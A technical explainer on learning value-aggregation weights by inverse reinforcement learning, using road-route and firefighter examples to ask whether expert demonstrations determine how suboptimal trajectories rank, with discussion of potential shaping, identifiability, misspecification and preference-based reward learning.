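# Ranking suboptimal trajectories with a value-aggregation function learned from expert demonstrations

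## Values, aggregation functions and the difference between imitating and ranking

A value-aggregation function combines scores for several separate values, such as safety and speed, into one score for a whole course of behaviour. Most drivers have something like it in their heads, since they can usually tell whether a faster route or one that burns less fuel is better overall. Researchers who build software to act on people's behalf want it to have the same function in explicit form. The function is hard to write by hand because few people know in numbers how much one value counts against another, so the usual alternative is to learn it from the choices of an expert, meaning anyone who acts well by their own priorities. An algorithm searches for the weights on each value that would explain those choices.

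An expert's choices are mostly good, so a function learned from them may not rank bad choices correctly, and some uses depend on that ranking.

### States, trajectories and value rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect numerical rewards. At each moment the agent is in a state, s, and takes an action, a. The world then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state or, if the agent acts partly at random, the probability π(a | s) of each action. An agent that follows a policy from a starting state to an end or a cut-off produces a trajectory, τ = ((s₀, a₀), …, (sₙ, aₙ)), the record of its states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by the expert.

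A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each action in each state. The return of a trajectory, R(τ), is the sum of those numbers along it. Later rewards are often reduced by a discount factor before they are added, but plain sums are enough for the examples below. A trajectory is suboptimal if its return, by the expert's own priorities, is lower than that of the best available trajectory.

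Everything so far uses a single reward. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value its own reward function. A value reward Rᵢ(s, a) measures how far action a in state s promotes value i. One of the paper's two simulated settings is a road network, where a state is a stretch of road, an action is the choice of the next stretch, and a trajectory is a trip. The value reward for efficiency is minus the travel time on a stretch, and the one for sustainability is minus the fuel used. The other setting is a burning building, where the same action can do well on one value and badly on another. Evacuating the occupants counts fully towards "proximity", the paper's name for saving lives no matter what, but it counts for less on professionalism as the fire gets fiercer, because it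 puts the firefighter's own life at risk.

The grounding is the full set of value rewards, G = (R₁, …, Rₘ) for m values. It fixes what the name of each value means in a particular domain. On the road, for example, "sustainability" could mean fuel use rather than noise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in the society they study shares one grounding and that people differ only in their priorities. They admit that this will not hold everywhere, for example in multicultural societies.

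Priorities enter through the aggregation function, f. It takes a trajectory's scores on the separate values and returns one number. Here f is a weighted sum in which no weight is negative:

R(τ) = f(R₁(τ), …, Rₘ(τ)) = w₁R₁(τ) + … + wₘRₘ(τ)

The restriction to weighted sums suits people who will accept a loss on one value for a large enough gain on another, but it is a poor fit for a driver who would accept no loss of safety, however much time that saved.

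### Two routes

The article's running example compares two routes between the same places on two values, efficiency and sustainability. Route 1 is short but goes through the city centre, where congestion increases fuel use. It scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. Route 2 follows a highway, takes a little longer and burns much less fuel. It scores −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. All scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

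Now take a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, so the weights are (2, 1). Route 1, through the city centre, totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6. Route 2, the highway, totals 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. This driver prefers the highway even though it is worse on efficiency, because its loss of 0.3 on efficiency, when doubled, is still smaller than its gain of 0.8 on sustainability. The driver would prefer the city centre only if the weight on efficiency were more than 8/3 times the weight on sustainability.

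Only the proportions of the weights affect the order, so (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) represent the same priorities. Changing the units of measurement, however, can change the order. If time were measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the weights (2, 1) would then put route 1 first, at −9.2 against −9.6. A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the grounding it multiplies, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that aggregation functions need careful reading for this reason.

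The weighted sum is also convenient because it gives the same result whether the weights are applied to each stretch of road or to the whole route. Suppose route 1 consists of three stretches, with efficiency scores of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.4 and sustainability scores of −0.6, −1.0 and −0.4. Applying the weights (2, 1) to each stretch gives −1.6, −2.8 and −1.2, which again add up to −5.6. The driver's priorities can therefore be written as one ordinary reward function, R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a), and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can plan with it. Most other ways of combining values lack this property. For instance, if f took the worse of the two scores, a trip with two stretches scoring (−1, −3) and (−3, −1) would get −4 as a whole, but its stretches would get −3 each, which add up to −6.

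### Imitating and ranking

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave an early statement of the problem for optimal behaviour. The answer is almost never unique, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. If the grounding is fixed and the aggregation function is a weighted sum, only the weights are unknown. Even then, the highway driver's behaviour shows only that the weight on efficiency is at most 8/3 times the weight on sustainability.

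How much this matters depends on what the learned function is for. It can be judged on imitation, meaning that an agent acting on it makes the expert's choices, or on ranking, meaning that it orders any two trajectories as the expert would. Adding a third route to the published example is enough to show the difference between these standards. The new route is a slow country road that takes longer than the highway but burns slightly less fuel.

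| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) | Total with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −3.8 |
| 2, highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −3.3 |
| 3, country road | −2.6 | −1.0 | −6.2 | −3.6 |

The driver's true weights are (2, 1), but an algorithm learns equal weights from the driver's daily trips on the highway. Equal weights also put the highway first, so the algorithm imitates the driver perfectly. However, it ranks the other two routes incorrectly, putting the country road above city traffic when the driver prefers city traffic. Observing more highway trips would not reveal this error, no matter how many there were.

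The converse does hold, at least where chance plays no part, because a function that orders every pair of trajectories correctly also ranks the best one first.

Both standards appear in the work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. They describe the objective of inverse reinforcement learning as a reward function whose optimal policy behaves like the expert, which is imitation. But they use ranking to define equivalence: two aggregated scores are equivalent when they put every pair in the same order. They call this order the agent's "value system".

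The imitation standard is easy to confuse with imitation learning, which is a family of methods. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) distinguishes imitation learning, which learns a policy, from inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function, and notes that not all researchers use the terms this way. A method that learns a reward function may still be tested only on whether the resulting behaviour matches the expert's. If it passes, it meets the imitation standard, but its ranking of all other behaviour remains untested.

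The ranking standard also assumes that a sum of rewards can produce the expert's order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some environments have trajectory orderings that no reward function on states and actions can reproduce. If an expert has such an ordering, there are no correct weights for an algorithm to find.

### When the order of poor options matters

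Ranking suboptimal trajectories correctly often doesn't matter. If the only aim is an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For example, a navigation system that serves one driver on one unchanging road map can rank all the suboptimal routes incorrectly and still give the driver the best route.

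If the highway is closed, the mistake in the table leads to a bad recommendation, because the driver would now go through the city centre but the system with equal weights proposes the country road. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies the general form of this problem, in which the learner has to act in a new environment or under constraints that the expert did not face. Its standard example is a robot that learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then has to work in the real world, where it may have less freedom. Copying the expert's policy can fail there, and reward functions that agree perfectly on the demonstrations can lead to different behaviour. When a constraint removes the best option, the learner has to choose the best of the options that were previously suboptimal.

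Sometimes no good option exists. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world with one goal square and one square on fire, where the task is usually described as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That description identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square, though most people would call the first much worse. An agent that cannot reach the goal can only choose between these two behaviours, which is one reason they treat an ordering of trajectories as a kind of task in its own right, alongside a set of acceptable policies.

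Judging other people's plans raises the same need. Someone who uses a learned function to compare two proposed routes, or to assess what another driver or machine has already done, will mostly be looking at trajectories that the expert would never have chosen. Negotiation also raises this need, and it is close to the purpose of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who work in Agreement Technologies, a field concerned with software agents that reach agreements on behalf of people. A compromise seldom gives anyone their first choice, so an agent that knows only the first choice of the person it represents has little basis for deciding what to concede.

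### Where the question comes from

The experiments in the same article raise the question of whether expert behaviour can teach such an order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learned the value rewards from pairs of trajectories, each with a number stating how much better one trajectory was than the other on a given value. They then held the value rewards fixed and learned the weights from expert behaviour alone, choosing weights that led to the same behaviour as the expert's. They therefore trained the weights by the imitation standard, but they afterwards tested the learned functions by the ranking standard, on randomly selected pairs of trajectories. For each of the two simulations, they reported that the learned functions also ordered suboptimal trajectories correctly in that simulation.

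This result is slightly at odds with the article's earlier warning that a reward function inferred from optimal behaviour may not reflect preferences among suboptimal options. The article gives this as a reason for learning the value rewards from comparisons, yet the weights were learned from expert behaviour. Either expert behaviour contains more information about poor trajectories than the warning suggests, or the correct order came largely from something else. It may well have come from the grounding, which was in place before the search for weights began, or from the test itself, because random pairs may be easy to order even with the wrong weights.

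## What expert behaviour reveals about the order of worse options

To see how much of the correct order could have come from the expert's behaviour alone, we can set the grounding aside and let the reward function take any form, instead of a weighted sum with a few unknown weights. We also assume that the learner has unlimited demonstrations, so anything it still cannot work out is missing from the behaviour itself.

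### An expert who always takes the best action

An expert faces a single state with three actions, a, b and c, each of which ends the trajectory, and always takes a. If the expert is strictly optimal, meaning that it takes only best actions, then a is at least as good as either b or c, but the expert's choices don't show how b compares with c. The expert would behave the same way whether the rewards for a, b and c were 10, 9 and −1,000 or 10, −1,000 and 9.

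Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) formalised this as a proposition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. There is an environment with a true reward function and a learned one, both of which make the expert's policy optimal. It also has two non-expert policies, one far worse than the other under the true rewards, that are equal under the learned rewards. The proof uses the three-action state. A learned reward of 1 for a and 0 for both b and c makes the expert's choice optimal, however far apart the true rewards of b and c are.

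The same paper gives a larger example, a 16 by 16 grid in which the even rows are clearly better places to be than the odd rows, though an observer cannot see this in the optimal policy. Castro and colleagues ran Abbeel and Ng's well-known 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm on demonstrations of that policy, with one feature per square so that it could represent any reward on the grid. The resulting policy did not distinguish between even and odd rows. The learned rewards also varied a good deal, which the paper attributes to the random policy from which the algorithm starts. Because the demonstrations did not settle the order of the rows, it depended partly on initialisation. When Castro and colleagues added demonstrations from worse agents, ranked by quality, their own method did learn to prefer the even rows.

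The grid result deserves less weight than the proof. A conference rejected the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it almost unrevised eight years later, largely because another researcher wanted to cite the proposition.

### Which actions are mistakes, and what they cost

With more than one state, an expert's policy contains rather more information. Let V\*(s) be the best return available from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The difference, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for every other, so it measures what a mistake costs. Where chance plays no part, the return of a complete trajectory is the best available return plus the (negative) advantages along the way:

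R(τ) = V\*(s₀) + A\*(s₀, a₀) + A\*(s₁, a₁) + …

A trajectory is complete if it runs until there is no more reward to collect. We can rank complete trajectories from the same start by adding up the reward lost to each mistake, giving later losses less weight if later rewards count for less. The remaining question is how much an observer can learn about these losses.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Their first case is a strictly optimal policy that the observer knows in every state, and that takes every best action at least sometimes. A reward function R′ fits such a policy exactly when some function Ψ, which gives each state a number, satisfies

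E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the best actions and no others. Here S′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and γ is the discount factor. Ψ turns out to be the best available return under R′. The best actions have to reach it exactly. All other actions have to fall short of it, and the inequality sets no limit on how far. So the policy shows which actions are mistakes, but the cost of each one could be any amount.

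This settles part of the order. Someone who takes a wrong turn and then drives perfectly has a better trip than someone who takes the same wrong turn and then makes another mistake, because the second trip has all the drawbacks of the first plus one more. But two trips with different mistakes could rank in either order.

Trajectories contain less information than the policy behind them. A strictly optimal expert never takes a suboptimal action, so its trajectories don't show what it would do after one. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states are then almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that they must not make it attractive to leave the visited states. Someone watching a driver who always takes the same route learns that no other route is better, but little else.

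### Experts who make informative errors

A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often. In Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of this behaviour, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA\*(s, a)), where β is positive and a larger β means the expert picks the best action more reliably. In the three-action state, let the rewards be 3, 2 and 0 and let β be 1. The expert then takes action a about 71% of the time, b about 26% and c about 3.5%. Because the expert takes b about e² times as often as c, an observer who knows the formula and β can infer that b is worth 2 more than c. An observer who doesn't know β can still infer the order of the actions and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

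The other common formula describes an expert who maximises causal entropy, which means that it wants a high return but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. For this kind of expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an identity that makes ranking very direct. With one start and no chance, it reduces to

R(τ) = constant + (1/β) log P(τ)

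where P(τ) is the probability that the expert takes all the actions in τ. To order two complete trajectories, it is enough to know which of them the expert produces more often. No reward function is needed.

However, the same formula implies that poor trajectories are rare. With β equal to 1, a trajectory whose return is 10 below the best occurs about 22,000 times less often than the best one. A real data set probably contains no such trajectories, although unlimited data would contain many. For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, for n demonstrations. This good rate does not remove the problem, because the mismatch is an average over what the expert does, and a trajectory that the expert almost never produces hardly affects it.

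With unlimited data, both kinds of soft-optimal expert are equally informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that either policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and a second kind of change that matters only when chance affects the next state. The expert's trajectories reveal as much as its policy, except for the rewards of unreachable steps, because a soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action.

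Random errors alone do not reveal the order of the worse options. An expert who takes action a 90% of the time and otherwise picks b or c by tossing a coin will demonstrate b and c repeatedly, but their order stays unknown because the errors don't depend on how bad the actions are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about "epsilon-greedy" experts, which act this way. Their policy identifies the best action but contains no information about how the others differ from it. An observer who mistook this expert for a soft-optimal one would conclude that b and c are equally good.

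### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the rewards without changing the policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states in which the task is over. Then replace the reward function R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering a state of high potential, which it loses on leaving. This shifts the long-run value of every action in a given state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences between the actions don't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that a soft-optimal policy depends only on those differences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour therefore identifies rewards on states and actions only up to shaping,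 however rich the data.

A small road map shows how this affects an order. A driver goes from home to the office through either a north or a south junction. The reward is minus the driving time, with no discounting. The north junction has a potential of −3, and every other place has a potential of 0.

| Stretch | Original reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to north junction | −2 | −3 | −5 |
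| North junction to office | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Home to south junction | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| South junction to office | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The complete trips keep their returns, −6 through the north and −5 through the south, so the driver still goes south. But after only one stretch, the northern trip is ahead under the original rewards, at −2 against −3, and behind under the new ones, at −5 against −3. Trips that start in different places can also change order. The trip from the south junction to the office returns −2 under both sets of rewards, while the trip from the north junction returned −4 and now returns −1, so it has gone from worse to better. The driver's choices can't show which set of rewards is right, however many we observe.

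The general rule is short. Along a trajectory of n steps the potentials cancel, except at the two ends:

R′(τ) = R(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

For a complete trajectory, the term for the last state disappears because the task has ended or discounting has reduced it to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The returns of complete trajectories from the same start therefore all shift by the same amount and keep their order. In a deterministic environment, a soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines this whole order, including the order of the worst trajectories.

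A fixed length is harmless if the expert plans for exactly that length, but it causes problems if the expert continues after the recording stops. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study tasks that end after a set number of steps. In their theorem, the potential after the last step is zero, so every full-length trajectory is complete.

### Comparing trajectories directly

Besides expert behaviour, people's judgements of which of two trajectories is better can provide information about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues analyse these judgements with the same tools. If the judges sometimes err, and err more often when two returns are close, unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to a narrower kind of potential shaping, in which every possible starting state has the same potential. This shaping shifts all returns equally, so it preserves the order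 even between trajectories that start in different states.

Judges who never err reveal less about the rewards than judges who sometimes do. Their comparisons show which of two trajectories is better but not by how much, so they cannot determine even the scale of the rewards. When judges do err, the frequency of their errors indicates the size of the difference, as it does with experts. If faultless judges compare fragments as well as complete trajectories, including single steps, their comparisons reveal the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero. How much more they reveal depends on the environment.

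The table compares these results, excluding unreachable steps. The last column applies to complete trajectories with no randomness.

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the rewards | Order of complete trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal policy, known in every state | Potential shaping and the cost of every mistake | Known if one trajectory has all the mistakes of the other and more |
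| Trajectories of a strictly optimal expert | The same, and almost everything in unvisited states | Best ones first, little else |
| Soft-optimal policy, or its trajectories | Potential shaping | Known for each start |
| Comparisons by judges who err in the way described | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starts | Known, also between starts |
| Comparisons by judges who never err | The same, the scale, and sometimes more | Known, also between starts |

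Much of this depends on the expert being soft-optimal, and some recent work tries to avoid that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best return. It keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Under certain conditions, the set converges to the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to that policy.

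That is a strong result about the best policy, but it doesn't rank the others. A constant reward function respects every upper limit, because under it no demonstrator falls short. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such degenerate rewards stay in the set, so no number of demonstrators described this way can show that b is strictly better than c.

Another option is to consider all the remaining reward functions rather than pick one arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity could harm a given application, then choose the answer that does best under the least favourable of these functions. Their algorithm uses this approach to compare two policies. This is useful for ranking because the method accounts for how uncertain the data leave each comparison, whereas a single learned reward function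 would order every pair without indicating that uncertainty.

### Where chance decides part of the outcome

So far the next state has depended only on the action. Now suppose that roadworks on the coast road send half the cars along an upper road and half along a lower road, and that neither offers any further choice. The upper road might carry a penalty of 0 and the lower road a penalty of 4, or the reverse. The coast road's average penalty is 2 in both cases, so a driver takes it equally often. The two resulting trajectories have opposite orders in the two cases, but we cannot infer the correct order from the driver's behaviour because the driver never chooses between them.

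Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the reward functions that produce a given causal-entropy policy π. With the symbols used here, it is

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

where v can be any function on states. Every choice of v gives a reward function that fits, and no other reward functions on states and actions do. This is potential shaping again, with Φ equal to −v, except that the next state enters as an average. A trajectory contains one actual next state. The averages along it do not cancel against the actual values, and what is left over can change the order even of complete trajectories from one start. In the identity of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour the same remainder appears as an extra term for luck, the difference between how promising the next state was and how promising it was expected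 to be. The frequency of the expert's actions contains no information about this term.

Expert behaviour reveals even less about the reward if the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the action. Raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another doesn't change what the expert does, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this "S′-redistribution" and prove that it can make the learned reward fail in a new environment, because wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, its average learned reward could be anything.

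Potential shaping and redistribution don't change the order of policies by expected return, provided that the environment and the starting states stay the same. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, and redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged. A soft-optimal expert's behaviour is therefore still enough to determine whether always taking the coast road is a better plan than always taking the motorway, but it may not be enough to determine which of two particular drives along the coast was better.

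More varied observations can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that an expert's rewards can be determined up to a constant if the same expert acts under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ sufficiently. In the example, it would help to watch the driver on a day when both roads are open and the driver is free to choose either.

### When the assumed expert is not the real one

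All the positive results above require a correct formula for how the expert's behaviour depends on its rewards. Even the two standard formulas for soft-optimal experts can give opposite orders for the same behaviour. Suppose a driver comes to a fork. The left road goes straight to the destination, and the right road goes to a square from which ten equally good streets lead to the destination. The driver turns right 60% of the time and then uses each of the ten streets equally often.

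If the driver is Boltzmann-rational, the more frequent turn is the better one, so every trip through the square beats the trip on the left. If the driver maximises causal entropy, trips are ranked by their total probability, which is 40% for the trip on the left and 6% for each trip through the square, so the trip on the left is the best. On this reading, the driver turns right so often because the ten streets allow random choices, which earn a bonus. Even unlimited observation of this driver would only make the percentages more precise and would not resolve the disagreement.

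Real experts probably fit neither formula. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives precise conditions for how far an expert may depart from each standard model before the inferences fail. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. More data does not correct such errors. A wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but it need not be the agent's own (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025).

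Steinhardt and Evans give a human example in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she starts on the last possible day. They analysed her behaviour with a model that assumes people act optimally apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, the model implied with near-certainty that she valued the finished task less than the effort it would take, which amounts to ranking "never do it" above "do it today". When she finished, the estimate recovered only to about its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as random errors. A second model, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate costs, never led to a confident conclusion that she didn't care.

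Predictive accuracy is a poor safeguard against this kind of error. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory that includes the goal but gets some details slightly wrong may do worse, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy would then discard it. The remaining theory would rank untried options badly wrong. If a short cut to the goal became available, it would rank another 99 boring days above the short cut.

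One could try to learn the behaviour model along with the rewards, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A person who always picks the best option acts exactly like a person with the opposite preferences who always picks the worst. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that a general bias towards simple explanations does not resolve this, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the true rewards are already known. That might work for a driver who follows a fixed set of instructions during a test. It is harder to see how it would work for someone's actual priorities, because nobody knows the true rewards.

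Steinhardt and Evans end with a case in which even experiments of every kind would fail to reveal what a person values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his choices in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Even with data from infinitely many such situations, a standard algorithm would rank a life with cigarettes above a life without them, and Bob might disagree with that ranking.

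## How the weights are learned, and which stage sees poor trajectories

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer only one weight for each value from expert behaviour, whereas the methods above infer a whole reward function. An earlier stage learns the value rewards from comparisons of trajectories instead of demonstrations.

### Stage one: learning the value rewards

Stage one runs separately for each value. Its data are pairs of trajectories, τ and τ′, each pair with a label y between 0 and 1 that says how much better τ is on that value:

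y = exp Rᵢ(τ) / (exp Rᵢ(τ) + exp Rᵢ(τ′))

A label of 0.5 means the two trajectories are equally good, a label near 1 means τ is far better, and a label near 0 means τ′ is far better.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and usually describes fallible judges. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual next step, which is to write each strength as the exponential of a score. Dividing through then gives the version in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023):

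y = 1 / (1 + exp(Rᵢ(τ′) − Rᵢ(τ)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula but don't assume a fallible judge. They treat y as a fixed measure of how much better τ is than the other trajectory, so the difference in score is log(y / (1 − y)). In the example with two routes, the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and the highway −2.1, which gives a label of 0.574. On sustainability the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, and the label is 0.310.

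A neural network holds the current guess at the value reward. It scores each step, the step scores add up to a return for each trajectory, and the same formula turns the two returns into a prediction p. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels:

L = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals y for every pair. Suppose the network starts by scoring both routes equally on sustainability. Its prediction is then 0.5, which is 0.19 too high, and this excess equals the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted difference in score. Training therefore lowers the city route's score relative to the highway's until it is 0.8 below.

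The loss is adapted from one that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents on video games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better or that the two were equally good, so each label was 1, 0 or 0.5. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of the answers were random, because people sometimes err even when the difference is obvious.

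Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues need finer labels because a weighted sum depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their direction. Suppose stage one learned sustainability scores of −1.0 for the city centre and −0.6 for the highway, half their true size. The routes would still be in the right order on each value. But with the weights (2, 1), the city centre would total −4.6 and the highway −4.8, which would reverse the driver's preference.

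Win-or-lose labels can reveal how much better one trajectory is than another if the judges err more often on close pairs, but Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing every pair many times. A graded label gives the size of the difference in a single comparison.

People can't supply such labels to three decimal places. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula, so that ratings of 4 and 2 would give a label of 0.881. The scale would then set the units, so if people rated safety out of 10 and speed out of 5, the weights would have to compensate for the difference. The experiments didn't need human ratings because the simulation computed every label from the true value rewards.

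### What the propositions guarantee

Three propositions in the article state when this training gives value rewards that are good enough for ranking.

Under Proposition 1, the learned return of each trajectory in the data set equals its true return plus a constant shared by all of them. The proposition assumes that the network can represent the true value reward, that training reaches the minimum of the loss, and that a chain of comparisons connects every trajectory to every other. The result follows because matching a label fixes the difference between two returns, and the chain carries these differences through the whole data set. If nobody had compared any city trip with any country trip, each group could have its own constant, and the order between the groups would be arbitrary.

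Under Proposition 2, every weighted sum ranks the trajectories in the same order as the true returns if the learned returns differ from them only by a constant for each value and one positive scale factor shared by all the values. The constants don't affect the order because each one raises or lowers all the trajectories equally. Without a shared scale factor, the order can change, as it did in the example where the sustainability scores were halved.

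Unlike the previous two results, Proposition 3 covers trajectories outside the data, but it requires a much stronger assumption. It assumes that the value reward at each step is a weighted sum of p features, which are observable properties such as fuel use or travel time, and that the learned function has the same form. Comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough to recover the value reward exactly and everywhere.

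With one feature, two trajectories are enough. If one trip takes 10 minutes and another 15, the label gives the difference in reward, and dividing it by 5 gives the reward per minute. Each further feature adds one unknown and requires one more trajectory. Suppose a matrix has one row for each trajectory, containing its p feature totals followed by a 1. The trajectories are "well-chosen" if this matrix has rank p + 1, so that no row is a linear combination of the others.

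The final 1 in each row guards against an ambiguity in the rewards. If every trajectory has 50 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step adds 5 to every return and leaves all comparisons between them unchanged. The firefighter data have this ambiguity because all the trajectories have 50 steps and the features could express such a shift. The shift could change the ranking only between trajectories of different lengths.

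The road network is close to the ideal case. Each of its value rewards is one of three features, so four trajectories would be enough in principle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 7,000 comparisons for each value, drawn from 2,500 trajectories.

In the burning building, the value rewards follow rules that depend on the situation. For example, preparing equipment earns 0.5 on professionalism if the equipment isn't ready and −1 if it is. A network with three hidden layers was trained to learn these rules from 10,000 comparisons among 9,000 trajectories. Proposition 3 does not apply to this network, so only testing can show whether it scores new trajectories correctly.

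### Stage two: learning the weights

In stage two the value rewards stay fixed, and the data consist of one agent's behaviour. The method is deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which comes from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015). It extends the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed to predict drivers' routes.

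Many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature totals as the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond matching those totals. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the result is the causal-entropy expert described earlier.

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. They noted that a network consisting of a single linear output with no constant term is equivalent to the 2008 method. Stage two trains such a network with the value rewards as inputs, so although it is called "deep", it is the 2008 method with value rewards in place of road features.

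The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats five steps:

1. Score every action in every state with the current weights: R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).
2. Compute a soft-optimal policy for these scores, working backwards from the end. The value of an action is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(S′)], the value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
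3. Count visits. Begin with the probability of each starting state, follow the policy forward one step at a time, and add up how often the learner can expect to take each action in each state. Call this number μ̂(s, a).
4. Subtract the expert's count, μ(s, a).
5. Adjust each weight, with a step size λ: wᵢ ← wᵢ − λ Σ (μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)) Rᵢ(s, a), where the sum runs over all states and actions.

The policy in the second step maximises causal entropy, with β equal to 1. The third step avoids listing every possible trajectory, whose number grows exponentially with length.

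The last step is simpler than it looks. Multiplying the learner's visits by the value rewards and adding up gives the learner's average total on value i. The same calculation with the expert's visits gives the expert's average total. The update is therefore

wᵢ ← wᵢ − λ (learner's average total on value i − expert's average total on value i)

The firefighter simulation has 1,200 states and seven actions, which makes 8,400 visit counts, but only two numbers affect the weights. The weight on a value falls if the learner collects more of that value than the expert does, and rises if it collects less.

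### One update with the published numbers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report average totals for firefighters with different priorities, which are enough to work through one update. In this example, the expert has a weight of 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity, and the learner's current weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The learner's totals below are those of a simulated expert with the learner's weights, whose policy is calculated in the same way as the learner's.

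| | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's average total | 4.532 | 3.275 |
| Expert's average total | 4.398 | 3.417 |
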